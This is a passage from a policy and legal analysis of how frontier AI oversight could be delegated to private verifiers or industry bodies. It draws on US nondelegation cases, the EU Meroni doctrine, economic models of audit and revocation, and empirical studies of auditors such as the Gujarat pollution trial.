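Much of the racing law's structure comes from the regulation of stockbrokers, which is also the usual model for an AI industry body. The Maloney Act of 1938 lets brokers regulate themselves through private associations overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most firms that deal in securities with the public must belong to one such association, FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) describes it as a private corporation that continues a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation.

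Most new FINRA rules need SEC approval, and the SEC can add to, change or delete existing ones. The SEC can also review any FINRA disciplinary decision, remove FINRA's directors for misconduct and, in extreme cases, revoke FINRA's registration. An appeal to the SEC normally suspends a FINRA fine, but not an expulsion.

That exception led to FINRA's only significant defeat. In 2022 FINRA sanctioned the brokerage firm Alpine Securities and ordered it to stop certain practices. FINRA later accused Alpine of violating the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. An expelled firm must stop trading at once, so it may go out of business before the SEC considers its appeal. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that Alpine would probably win on this point. Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the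 SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out.

Notice & Comment's *The D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA's Wings* points out that the court avoided the larger question of whether FINRA exercises too much executive power with too little supervision. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the panel was unanimous about expulsion but split two to one on FINRA's broader authority.

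Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined on June 2, 2025 to hear Alpine's appeal. In April 2026 a district judge dismissed most of the constitutional claims brought by Alpine and another firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). The judge said their remaining claim, that they had a right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court. FINRA's structure has survived so far, but a Supreme Court ruling upholding the Fifth Circuit's decision in the racing case would invite new challenges to it.

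### Control before anyone is bound

These cases suggest that legislators drafting an AI bill could test it by asking whether a public agency can approve, change and overrule the private body's actions before they bind anyone. An arrangement that passes this test is safe under every decision so far. One that offers only a later appeal might survive in the Sixth Circuit but not in the Fifth.

The power to revoke a mandate does not satisfy this test. The SEC could have revoked FINRA's registration at any time, but that would not have helped Alpine, which needed one particular decision stopped. Proposals that rely on revoking a verifier's licence for bad work therefore also need a way to overrule its individual decisions.

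Federal agencies also need clear permission from Congress to delegate their decisions to outside parties, as the D.C. Circuit held in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). This limits what the White House could build on its autumn accord with developers. The companies may agree to follow an industry body's rules, but officials cannot make those rules legally binding just by announcing it.

Making the body more public could avoid the private nondelegation doctrine, but other requirements would then apply. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government for constitutional purposes because Congress had created it by statute to pursue public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. An AI body built this way would fall outside the doctrine, but Congress would have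 to give it an "intelligible principle" to follow, a standard that courts have applied leniently. Those in charge would also probably be federal officers, whom the president, a department head or a court must appoint.

Some lawyers would extend the rule on appointments to private bodies. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* summarises a brief that Volokh drafted with a law school clinic for the racing case. The brief argues that anyone with a continuing position and significant federal authority is an officer, whoever employs them, because otherwise the government could escape the Constitution's limits by setting up a company. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because it considers the Authority private. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument, an industry body whose members chose its directors could not hold binding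 power over AI developers, however closely an agency supervised it. Licensed verifiers with only an advisory role would be much less exposed to this challenge.

### The Meroni doctrine in the European Union

The European rule comes from a court case about a levy on steelmakers. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, charged the levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. It left much of the work, including calculating how much each company owed, to two Brussels bodies organised under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice annulled it in 1958.

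Under the Meroni doctrine, a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use against objective criteria that it has set. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate would then be making policy, which would upset the balance of powers in the treaties. The delegate's decisions must also meet the duties that would have bound the institution, such as giving reasons and submitting to judicial review. In Meroni, the Brussels bodies that received the delegated powers had escaped those duties.

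American courts focus on who makes the final decision, while the Court of Justice of the European Union gives more weight to how much discretion the delegate has. Suppose a law told a private firm to approve any model whose benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and let an official reverse the firm's decision. An American court might accept this arrangement because the official could overrule the firm, but the Court of Justice would probably object that the firm was still choosing how to weigh benefits against lives.

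The Court of Justice relaxed the *Meroni* doctrine in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a public agency, to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and governments feared that they were making bank failures worse. The United Kingdom argued that deciding when to impose a ban involved the kind of discretion that *Meroni* prohibits.

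The Court disagreed because the regulation tightly limited ESMA's power. ESMA could act only against a threat to the financial system or to the orderly working of markets, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies and review each ban at least every three months, and courts could review its decisions. The Court also stressed that EU legislation had created ESMA, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private. The judgment therefore leaves considerable room for delegating power to a public AI agency but little for delegating it to a private verifier.

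The EU's powers over general-purpose AI models stay within this limit. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but the Commission itself decides whether to restrict the model.

### Privately written standards

Private bodies also influence the law by writing technical standards. The European Commission asks an organisation such as CEN, a private association of national standards bodies, to write a standard supporting a piece of legislation. Once the Commission publishes a reference to this "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The AI Act uses this method.

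In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a European standard written by a private body was part of EU law. A builder had used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt in a Dublin youth centre, and the floors and walls cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The contract referred to an Irish version of the standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard. The Court of Justice said it could, because the private body had written the standard at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the standard had legal effects once the Commission published a reference to it.

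Standards bodies earn money by selling copies of their standards. When two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, the Commission refused on copyright grounds. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal in March 2024. It held that people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that this public interest overrode the standards bodies' commercial interest. It did not decide whether such standards can be protected by copyright.

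Together, these judgments make a privately written AI standard much more like public law. If a standard specified how many attacks a model must resist, a company or a citizen could read it and a court could settle its meaning. But neither judgment gives the public a vote on that number, and the Commission might lack the expertise to challenge it.

American agencies also often adopt private standards. Under federal publication rules, an agency that incorporates a private standard into a regulation adopts only the edition it has approved, and later revisions don't change the legal requirement until the agency acts again. This safeguard fits the nondelegation cases because it prevents a private body from changing federal law by revising its own standard. The same rule would be awkward for frontier AI, where a test can become useless within months. A statute requiring developers to meet "the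 current industry standard" would stay up to date, but it would give the industry a legislative power. Naming a particular edition would be safer in court, though that edition might soon be obsolete.

### Four arrangements for frontier AI

The risks differ greatly between the main ways of delegating oversight:

| Arrangement | Risk in the United States | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer certifies itself | Low, unless the certificate limits other people's rights | Already common in product law |
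| Industry body binds rivals | High without prior agency control | Probably invalid if it has wide discretion |
| Verifier gives advice | Low | Acceptable if the public authority really decides |
| Verifier's refusal blocks release | High without a prompt official decision | Depends on precise criteria and judicial review |

Letting a developer certify itself creates the worst conflict of interest of these arrangements, but it is among the safest legally, because the developer is complying with a rule and gains no power over anyone else. American carmakers have certified their own vehicles against federal safety standards since the 1960s. People endangered by a careless certificate have little constitutional protection, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the government generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private harm.

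The position changes if the certificate binds outsiders. Congress can limit liability itself, as it did for nuclear accidents. But if a developer's own finding that its model was safe automatically ended other people's claims against it, the developer would be deciding the rights of people it had injured, and they could bring a serious due process challenge. Treating the certificate as evidence in court, as California does with its audits, avoids this problem.

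Suppose Congress let the five leading developers set binding security rules by majority vote, and three voted to require a data centre that costs $2 billion. The two that could not afford it would have almost the same case as the small coal producers in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Giving the industry body a majority of independent directors would help it answer the due process claim, and the Fifth Circuit rejected such a claim against the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. But the body would still need an agency able to rewrite its rules and, to be safe, official approval before it investigated, fined or excluded a developer. Agreements among competitors may also bring antitrust suits.

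The coal boards of 1937 and the telephone fund are good precedents for a licensed verifier whose report is advisory. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model, so a verifier's finding would not bind the developer. A bad report might embarrass the company or lower its share price, but it would not legally prohibit anything. The verifier's right to inspect records is the most likely target of a constitutional challenge, because the Fifth Circuit counts searches and demands for documents as law enforcement. The bill reduces this risk by leaving it to the government to fine a developer that refuses access. Letting a developer take a disputed request to the Under Secretary before handing over the records would reduce it further.

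A private verifier whose refusal blocks a model's release would hold a veto. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable veto in *Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), where a city allowed a home for elderly poor people only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. The neighbours could refuse for any reason, and nobody could overrule them. A verifier would at least have to apply a legal standard. If the law required a model to resist 99.9% of a fixed set of attacks, the verifier would base a refusal on a measurement that others could repeat. If the law required only that benefits outweigh risks, the verifier would have much more discretion, and the developer would have a much stronger case against the veto.

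Whether a developer can choose among verifiers also affects the argument. A refusal by one of several licensed firms is an inconvenience, but if only one firm has the staff and computing power to do the work, its refusal keeps the model off the market, much as expulsion would have kept Alpine out of business. Even if an appeal succeeded after three months, rivals might have overtaken the model by then.

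Congress could avoid most of these constitutional problems by requiring government clearance for release and treating the verifier's finding as a recommendation. For example, an official might have 14 days to confirm or reject a verifier's refusal, while the statute kept the model off the market. The official would have to decide, because if silence made the refusal final, no agency would have approved it.

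A wrongful approval is much harder to challenge in court than a wrongful refusal. A developer whose model is refused has an obvious injury and can sue, but a member of the public who fears that a verifier has passed a dangerous model would struggle to show the concrete and imminent harm that federal courts require. Litigation will therefore tend to restrain strict verifiers more than lenient ones.

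As Sexton warns, giving an official the final say would also take away some of the political independence that makes verifiers attractive. But American law probably requires it if a verifier's refusal can keep a model off the market.

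## Formal models of audit and revocation

An official with the final say over releasing an AI model can still decide badly if the people who tested the model hide what they found. Economists study this problem with the principal-agent model, in which a principal, such as a government, gives a task to an agent, such as a developer or a verifier. The agent knows more about the task than the principal does and has different goals. The principal-agent model helps show when delegation is worth the risk and how likely revocation must be to keep the agent honest.

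### Expertise against bias

Two results are standard in this literature. The ally principle is that, other things being equal, principals delegate more to agents who share their preferences. In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) describe it as an axiom of institutional design. The uncertainty principle is that principals delegate more when they are less sure what to do themselves.

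Both follow from a simple version of a model that goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose every new AI model needs some number of weeks of testing, and the cost of getting the number wrong rises with the square of the error. The government's best guess is typically off by σ weeks. The developer knows the right number but always prefers b weeks fewer. The expected cost is σ² if the government decides and b² if the developer does, so the government should delegate when

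b² < σ².

If the government's guess is typically off by four weeks, its squared error is 16. The government should let the developer decide if the developer would cut three weeks, because the squared error is then only 9. If the developer would cut six weeks, the squared error is 36, and the government should use its own guess.

In frontier AI the two principles conflict. Officials are very uncertain, which favours delegation, but the companies that could resolve the uncertainty have the strongest reasons to release early, which is a reason not to delegate to them. A new generation of models may worsen both problems, because officials know less about it and the developer gains more by being first.

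An outside verifier is less biased than the developer but knows less. If its random error is typically three weeks and its bias towards its client is one week, the expected loss is 3² + 1² = 10, which is lower than the government's 16. If dependence on the client's fees raises the bias to three weeks, the expected loss is 3² + 3² = 18, and the government would do better to guess. Whether delegation is worthwhile can therefore depend on who pays the verifier.

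*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that both principles can fail for moderately biased agents when only a limited number of situations can arise, and that the principal may then prefer an amateur to an expert. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) finds that surprisingly few results in this field depend on the principal's dislike of risk, so the example's squared cost matters less than it might seem. But the example treats a week too little as no worse than a week too much. That is wrong for a model that could cause a disaster, and it makes delegation to the developer look better than it is.

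### When honesty pays

A biased agent may still behave honestly if it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Suppose a developer with a mandate to test its own models finds a breach of the rules that it would rather hide. It gains G by hiding the breach. An audit detects the breach with probability q, in which case the developer pays a fine F and the authority revokes the mandate with probability r. The mandate is worth V to the developer.

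An honest developer keeps V. A dishonest one can expect V + G − q(F + rV). Honesty therefore pays when

q(F + rV) ≥ G.

Suppose a developer earns $500 million by hiding a breach to launch earlier, and audits catch 30% of such breaches. To deter this, the expected punishment after detection must be at least $500 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.67 billion. A fine equal to 90 days of the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty would be $90 million, so the expected loss from revocation must be at least $1.58 billion. If the mandate is worth $10 billion, r must be at least about 0.16, meaning the authority would have to revoke the mandate after roughly one detected breach in six.

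The required chance of revocation changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of revocation needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Audits catch 60% of breaches | 0.07 |
| Audits catch 5% of breaches | 0.99 |
| Fine is $900 million | 0.08 |
| Mandate is worth $1 billion | Over 1, so honesty never pays |

Doubling the detection rate increases compliance about as much as multiplying the fine by ten. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about India's data protection law. In its example, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a sanction costs it 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. The company complies if the combined chance of a breach and its detection is above about 3%, so the enforcement body's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026),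 which models audits of whether AI companies honour requests to delete personal data, also finds that raising fines beyond a certain point does little to increase compliance.

The last row of the table raises a difficulty for revocable mandates, because the threat of revocation deters a company less when revocation would do it less harm. A testing mandate is worth $10 billion to the company only if losing it would delay major releases or drive away large customers.

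The condition also leaves out the harm to everyone else. Suppose a hidden flaw could cause $10 trillion of damage and the company is worth $1 trillion. Its owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so they have no financial reason to care about the other $9 trillion, and no fine could make them pay it. A fine collected after a catastrophe would do little good anyway. The law should therefore punish false test reports even when nothing has gone wrong.

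The calculation also assumes that a company decides as one person. An employee whose bonus depends on a launch may hide a bad result even if the company can expect to lose by hiding it. The developer also partly controls q as long as it decides what auditors may see.

Stricter enforcement may also slow the adoption of AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines raise spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI. Slower adoption would be a real loss for ordinary uses of AI, though a small one compared with a catastrophe.

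### Whether the authority would revoke

In models of deterrence, punishment is often automatic. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), for example, developers that release unsafe systems suffer a fixed penalty, and a larger penalty makes safe development more attractive. But an authority has to choose whether to revoke a mandate, and the developer will try to predict that choice.

When the authority detects a breach, it is too late to undo it. If the authority considers only future consequences, it will revoke the mandate when the harm that revocation would prevent, D, exceeds the harm from losing the holder's services, C. This second harm includes delayed releases and any mistakes by a less capable successor.

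Suppose breaches vary in seriousness, so that D is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $6 billion. If nobody else can do the work well, C might be $5.5 billion. The authority would then revoke in only one case in twelve, so r would be about 0.08, half of what the earlier example requires. If a trained standby tester reduced C to $4 billion, r would rise to about 0.33 and the developer would do better to be honest. A budget office that judged the standby by its workload would probably cut it, because it might never take over a test.

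If C is above $6 billion, the authority never revokes the mandate, so the developer can ignore the threat. A developer can raise C by keeping its methods secret or hiring the outsiders who might replace it. The same problem arises with private verifiers, as it did in accounting after the fall of Arthur Andersen left only four large firms.

An authority might revoke a mandate to deter the other holders, even when the revocation itself does more harm than good. This makes sense when there are hundreds of holders, but with about five frontier developers, there are few others to deter and each revocation does considerable harm.

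Legislators could instead make revocation compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act does for verifiers on certain findings. But an official who would have to revoke a licence after such a finding can avoid making it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, point out that many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers when the law makes prison mandatory.

### Paying private regulators to look

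Private regulators also have an incentive to test superficially, because thorough testing costs more and a government that cannot tell the difference will pay the same for both. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the regulatory markets proposed by Clark and Hadfield to examine which payments would lead private regulators to test thoroughly.

The model has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, and its main example runs as follows:

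1. Each regulator chooses thorough or superficial methods. Thorough methods reduce its profit by one unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. Superficial methods never catch one.
2. The companies see this choice and then race in pairs to develop a valuable AI system. A company may always take precautions, never take them, or take them only under a thorough regulator.
3. Skipping precautions makes a company one and a half times as fast but carries a 60% risk of a disaster that destroys its winnings.
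4. A company that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe one.
5. Regulators and companies tend to copy their more successful peers, and occasionally one tries something new.

Bova and colleagues then calculate how often each combination of behaviour occurs in the long run. They chose parameter values for which the companies would do better as a group if all were safe, but competition pushes each to take the risk.

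They compare two ways for the government to pay a regulator 1.2 units per company. Under a bounty scheme, the regulator receives the money only when it catches an unsafe company. Under what they call a vigilant scheme, every regulator receives the money but must return it if it misses an unsafe company. The regulator's profits, worked out from their formulas, are:

| What companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, superficial | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, superficial |
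|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because companies behave when they see that a regulator is thorough, so the regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses a unit of payoff. Regulators then learn to be superficial, and companies go back to taking risks. In the later, published version of the model, Bova et al. (2024) report that spending more on bounties does not help and that adding bounties to the vigilant scheme weakens it.

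The vigilant scheme pays regulators for deterring unsafe behaviour, even when there is none to catch. It works when the payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough, which is one unit here. But it stops working once companies are safe out of habit, because a superficial regulator then earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2 (top row of the table). Some regulators therefore become lax, and unsafe behaviour returns until being thorough earns more again.

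Bova and colleagues also compare private regulators with a government regulator that is equally good at detection. The government regulator deters all unsafe behaviour where society would want companies to be safe, but it also slows companies down where the risk is low and society would prefer speed. Private regulators find thorough work unprofitable in those low-risk cases and stop doing it, which Bova and colleagues count in their favour. But they find that the government's overregulation hardly matters once the harm to outsiders is large enough. Catastrophic risk is the clearest case of such harm, so this argument for private regulators is weakest at the frontier. There, the case for private regulators depends on their being better than government at finding problems, which this comparison cannot test because Bova and colleagues assume the two are equally good.

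Several features of the model fit frontier AI poorly. Bova and colleagues assign companies to regulators, so no regulator can win clients by being lenient, and they do not model capture or collusion. Reducing the number of auditors to about ten does not change the results, but reducing the number of AI companies to about ten weakens the benefits, and fewer companies than that develop frontier AI.

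The vigilant scheme also requires the government to discover what a regulator missed. For rare disasters, the government could measure verifiers' detection rate without waiting for an accident by giving them a model with a deliberately hidden flaw and seeing who finds it. The FRONTIER Act would penalise verifiers for problems they miss, but it provides no public payment to make thorough work profitable.

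### Sanctions short of revocation

Bova et al. regard shutting an established company out of its market as implausible, and note that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced antitrust penalties. Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had already argued, more broadly, that an agency whose only real power is to withdraw a licence, for example by taking a television station off the air, can use it only against extraordinary offences. Companies know this, so a very severe law can fail to regulate them much.

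Ayres and Braithwaite propose an enforcement pyramid. Most cases stay at the base, where the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the licence, and finally revokes it.

The earlier example shows why the intermediate steps matter. Suppose the authority would revoke the $10 billion mandate after only 5% of detected breaches. With the $90 million fine, the expected punishment after detection is $590 million. At a 30% detection rate, the developer expects to lose $177 million by cheating, less than the $500 million it gains. Now suppose the authority also imposes a restriction costing the developer $1 billion, such as a compulsory outside test of its next release, in 60% of detected cases, and a suspension costing $3 billion in 25%. The expected punishment after detection rises to $1.94 billion. The developer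 then expects to lose $582 million by cheating, which is more than it gains, even though the authority revokes the mandate no more often than before.

The FRONTIER Act has few such steps between an ignored recommendation and an emergency order, whereas the EU's AI Act has several.

Ayres and Braithwaite also want regulators to begin gently and forgive companies that return to compliance, an approach they take from the political scientist John Scholz's work on repeated games. In Scholz's example of a pollution rule, a firm that cooperates with a flexible regulator pays $2 million a year. It could cheat and pay $1 million, but the regulator would retaliate with strict enforcement, and the firm would pay $4 million in the next round to regain the regulator's trust. Cheating saves $1 million now but costs an extra $2 million later, so a firm does better to comply if it cares more than half as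 much about the next round as about this one.

A developer that believes it is close to a decisive lead may not care much about the next round. The strategy is therefore least reliable when the race is closest, and the authority then needs the power to stop a release immediately.

Their other reason for starting with persuasion comes from Braithwaite's interviews with executives and inspectors in mining, medicine and nursing homes. Many managers obeyed costly rules because they thought it was right, and resented inspectors who treated them as cheats. Others exploited any regulator that relied on goodwill. Friendly inspectors also learned more, because staff would quietly tell them where to look. This matters for frontier AI, where employees may know about a problem long before an auditor could find it.

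Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that agencies with very severe powers rarely need to use them. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators had identified a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. But the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, and a captured agency would also leave its powers largely unused. A later paper, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, argues that the claim fails as a general theory because peaceful resistance movements succeed more often than armed ones. That evidence is about political violence, so it has little bearing on licences.

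Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency that has never used a power may lose in court or give way politically when it first tries to. A developer may also profit more from a breach than it would lose from any available sanction. Briefly suspending mandates in minor cases would make a failed first attempt less likely.

### A third party at the table

Cooperation between a regulator and a company brings a danger of capture. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that cooperation develops most easily when an agency oversees a few firms in one industry, the same inspectors meet the same firms repeatedly, and many inspectors used to work in the industry. Capture and corruption also develop under these conditions, most of which are present in frontier AI.

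In one model, capture changes what the regulator cares about. The regulator gives its own concerns a weight of 1 − α and the company's interests a weight of α. In an example game, each side scores 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both fight. If only one side cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 5. Tolerating a cheating company is then worth 5α to the regulator and fighting back is worth 2, so the regulator stops fighting back once α is above 0.4.

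A little sympathy for the company, measured by α, can be useful in a regulator. Imposing pointless rules on a cooperative company is worth 5(1 − α) to the regulator, while cooperating is worth 4, so the regulator prefers to cooperate when α is above 0.2. But the company has an incentive to keep lobbying until α passes 0.4.

Their remedy, which they call tripartism, is to bring a public interest group into the process. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue the company. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. If lobbying costs $20 million for the regulator and for each group, having four groups would raise the total from $20 million to $100 million.

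This is still cheap for a developer that stands to gain $500 million. Better protection comes from the fact that some activists cannot be bought at any price and that other groups can replace a captured one. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want groups to compete for the seat.

The usual objection is that campaigners prefer a public fight to a sensible compromise. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states was less effective where workers filed more complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints, and that groups fight hardest when they have no other influence. Their reply is plausible, though partly a prediction about how groups would behave with powers they have seldom had.

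Full test results for frontier AI could include instructions for attacking a model or making a weapon, so at least some members of a campaign group would need security clearance to see them. In the United States, such a group would also rarely meet the federal courts' requirements for bringing a case. Including the group in discussions and giving it access to the evidence would be easier than giving it the right to sue.

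Publishing the results would let the wider public play part of this role. In an earlier model, regulation was effective and development was safe only if users based their trust in developers on how well regulators performed. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators who investigate and inform users. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) also lets regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, and compares users who know a regulator's reputation with users who do not. Users can pressure a regulator in this way only if they can find out what it has done, which is difficult when an office such as CAISI stops publishing its evaluations.

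## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors and self-regulation

In the deterrence model, a developer's honesty depends heavily on the chance that an audit catches a breach. Economists have measured how often auditors in other industries report breaches. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed the audit rules for some factories and had independent engineers repeat the auditors' readings.

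### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took water and air samples, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples, even though the rules looked strict. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and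 electricity. But the regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
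2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

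Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems:

| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system removed about four-fifths of the false passes. If auditors never invented a violation, they reported about 35% of true violations under the old system and about 86% under the new one. In the earlier example of a developer with a $10 billion mandate, the same improvement in detection would cut the required chance of revocation from about 0.13 to 0.05.

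In the old reports, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of back-checks. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The new system reduced this clustering but did not end it.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

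About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

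Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to have consequences for them, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say which of the four changes mattered most, because they tested them as a package. They have some evidence for accuracy pay, since reported pollution jumped when it began. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant, and if plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be profitable. The Gujarat trial offers no evidence that central payment works when the audited firm has some choice of auditor, as developers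 would under AI proposals such as ARI's public fund.

The team tentatively estimates that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. But it ran for only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### More inspections, little more compliance

The same team ran a second experiment alongside the audit trial, using the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants raised compliance only slightly. An earlier version of the paper reports that these plants were more than twice as likely to receive a citation, but that the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

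The regulator had already been choosing which plants to inspect, visiting half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. They also find that the regulator knew little about what plants were emitting, and that better monitoring would cut pollution further.

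Doubling the number of inspections therefore does not necessarily double the chance of detection, which is what deters a company in the formal models. A law requiring two AI audits a year instead of one might achieve very little if both auditors followed the same checklist. The result is also a reason to give verifiers some freedom to investigate what worries them.

### Auditors who compete for clients

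No comparable experiment isolates the effect of competition between auditors, but several large observational studies examine it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed a higher share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The law fixed the standard, so this leniency was illegal.

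Emissions testers worked to a fixed standard, yet competition among them was associated with lower quality. This casts some doubt on Hadfield and Clark's expectation that private regulators in a regulatory market will compete on cost while the licence holds quality constant. Bennett and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where testers cannot compete on price. A public fund that paid every AI verifier the same fee but let developers choose among them might therefore strengthen verifiers' incentive to be lenient.

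*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited before, or when the team had less experience or training. Some of this may reflect real differences between factories. For example, a supplier may have fixed its problems before the same auditor returns. But the result on payment is consistent with the Gujarat trial, where random assignment rules out such explanations.

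Credit ratings are a closer parallel to AI, because raters make judgements about rare events. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers for its ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match them once issuers paid. They rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

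Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default, and presents the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information. One plausible reason is that companies tell more to an agency they have hired. If so, an AI developer might similarly show more to a verifier it chose than to one it had not chosen, unless the law gave both the same access.

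Changing the payer can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors favour those investors' positions, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. An insurer that paid for AI audits might similarly prefer findings that justified raising a premium or denying a claim.

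More competition among rating agencies seems to have made ratings worse in at least one case. S&P and Moody's had long dominated the market for bond ratings when Fitch gained a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that as Fitch grew, ratings from S&P and Moody's rose, matched market yields less closely and predicted default less well. Fitch did not gain its share at random, so other changes in the market could explain part of this.

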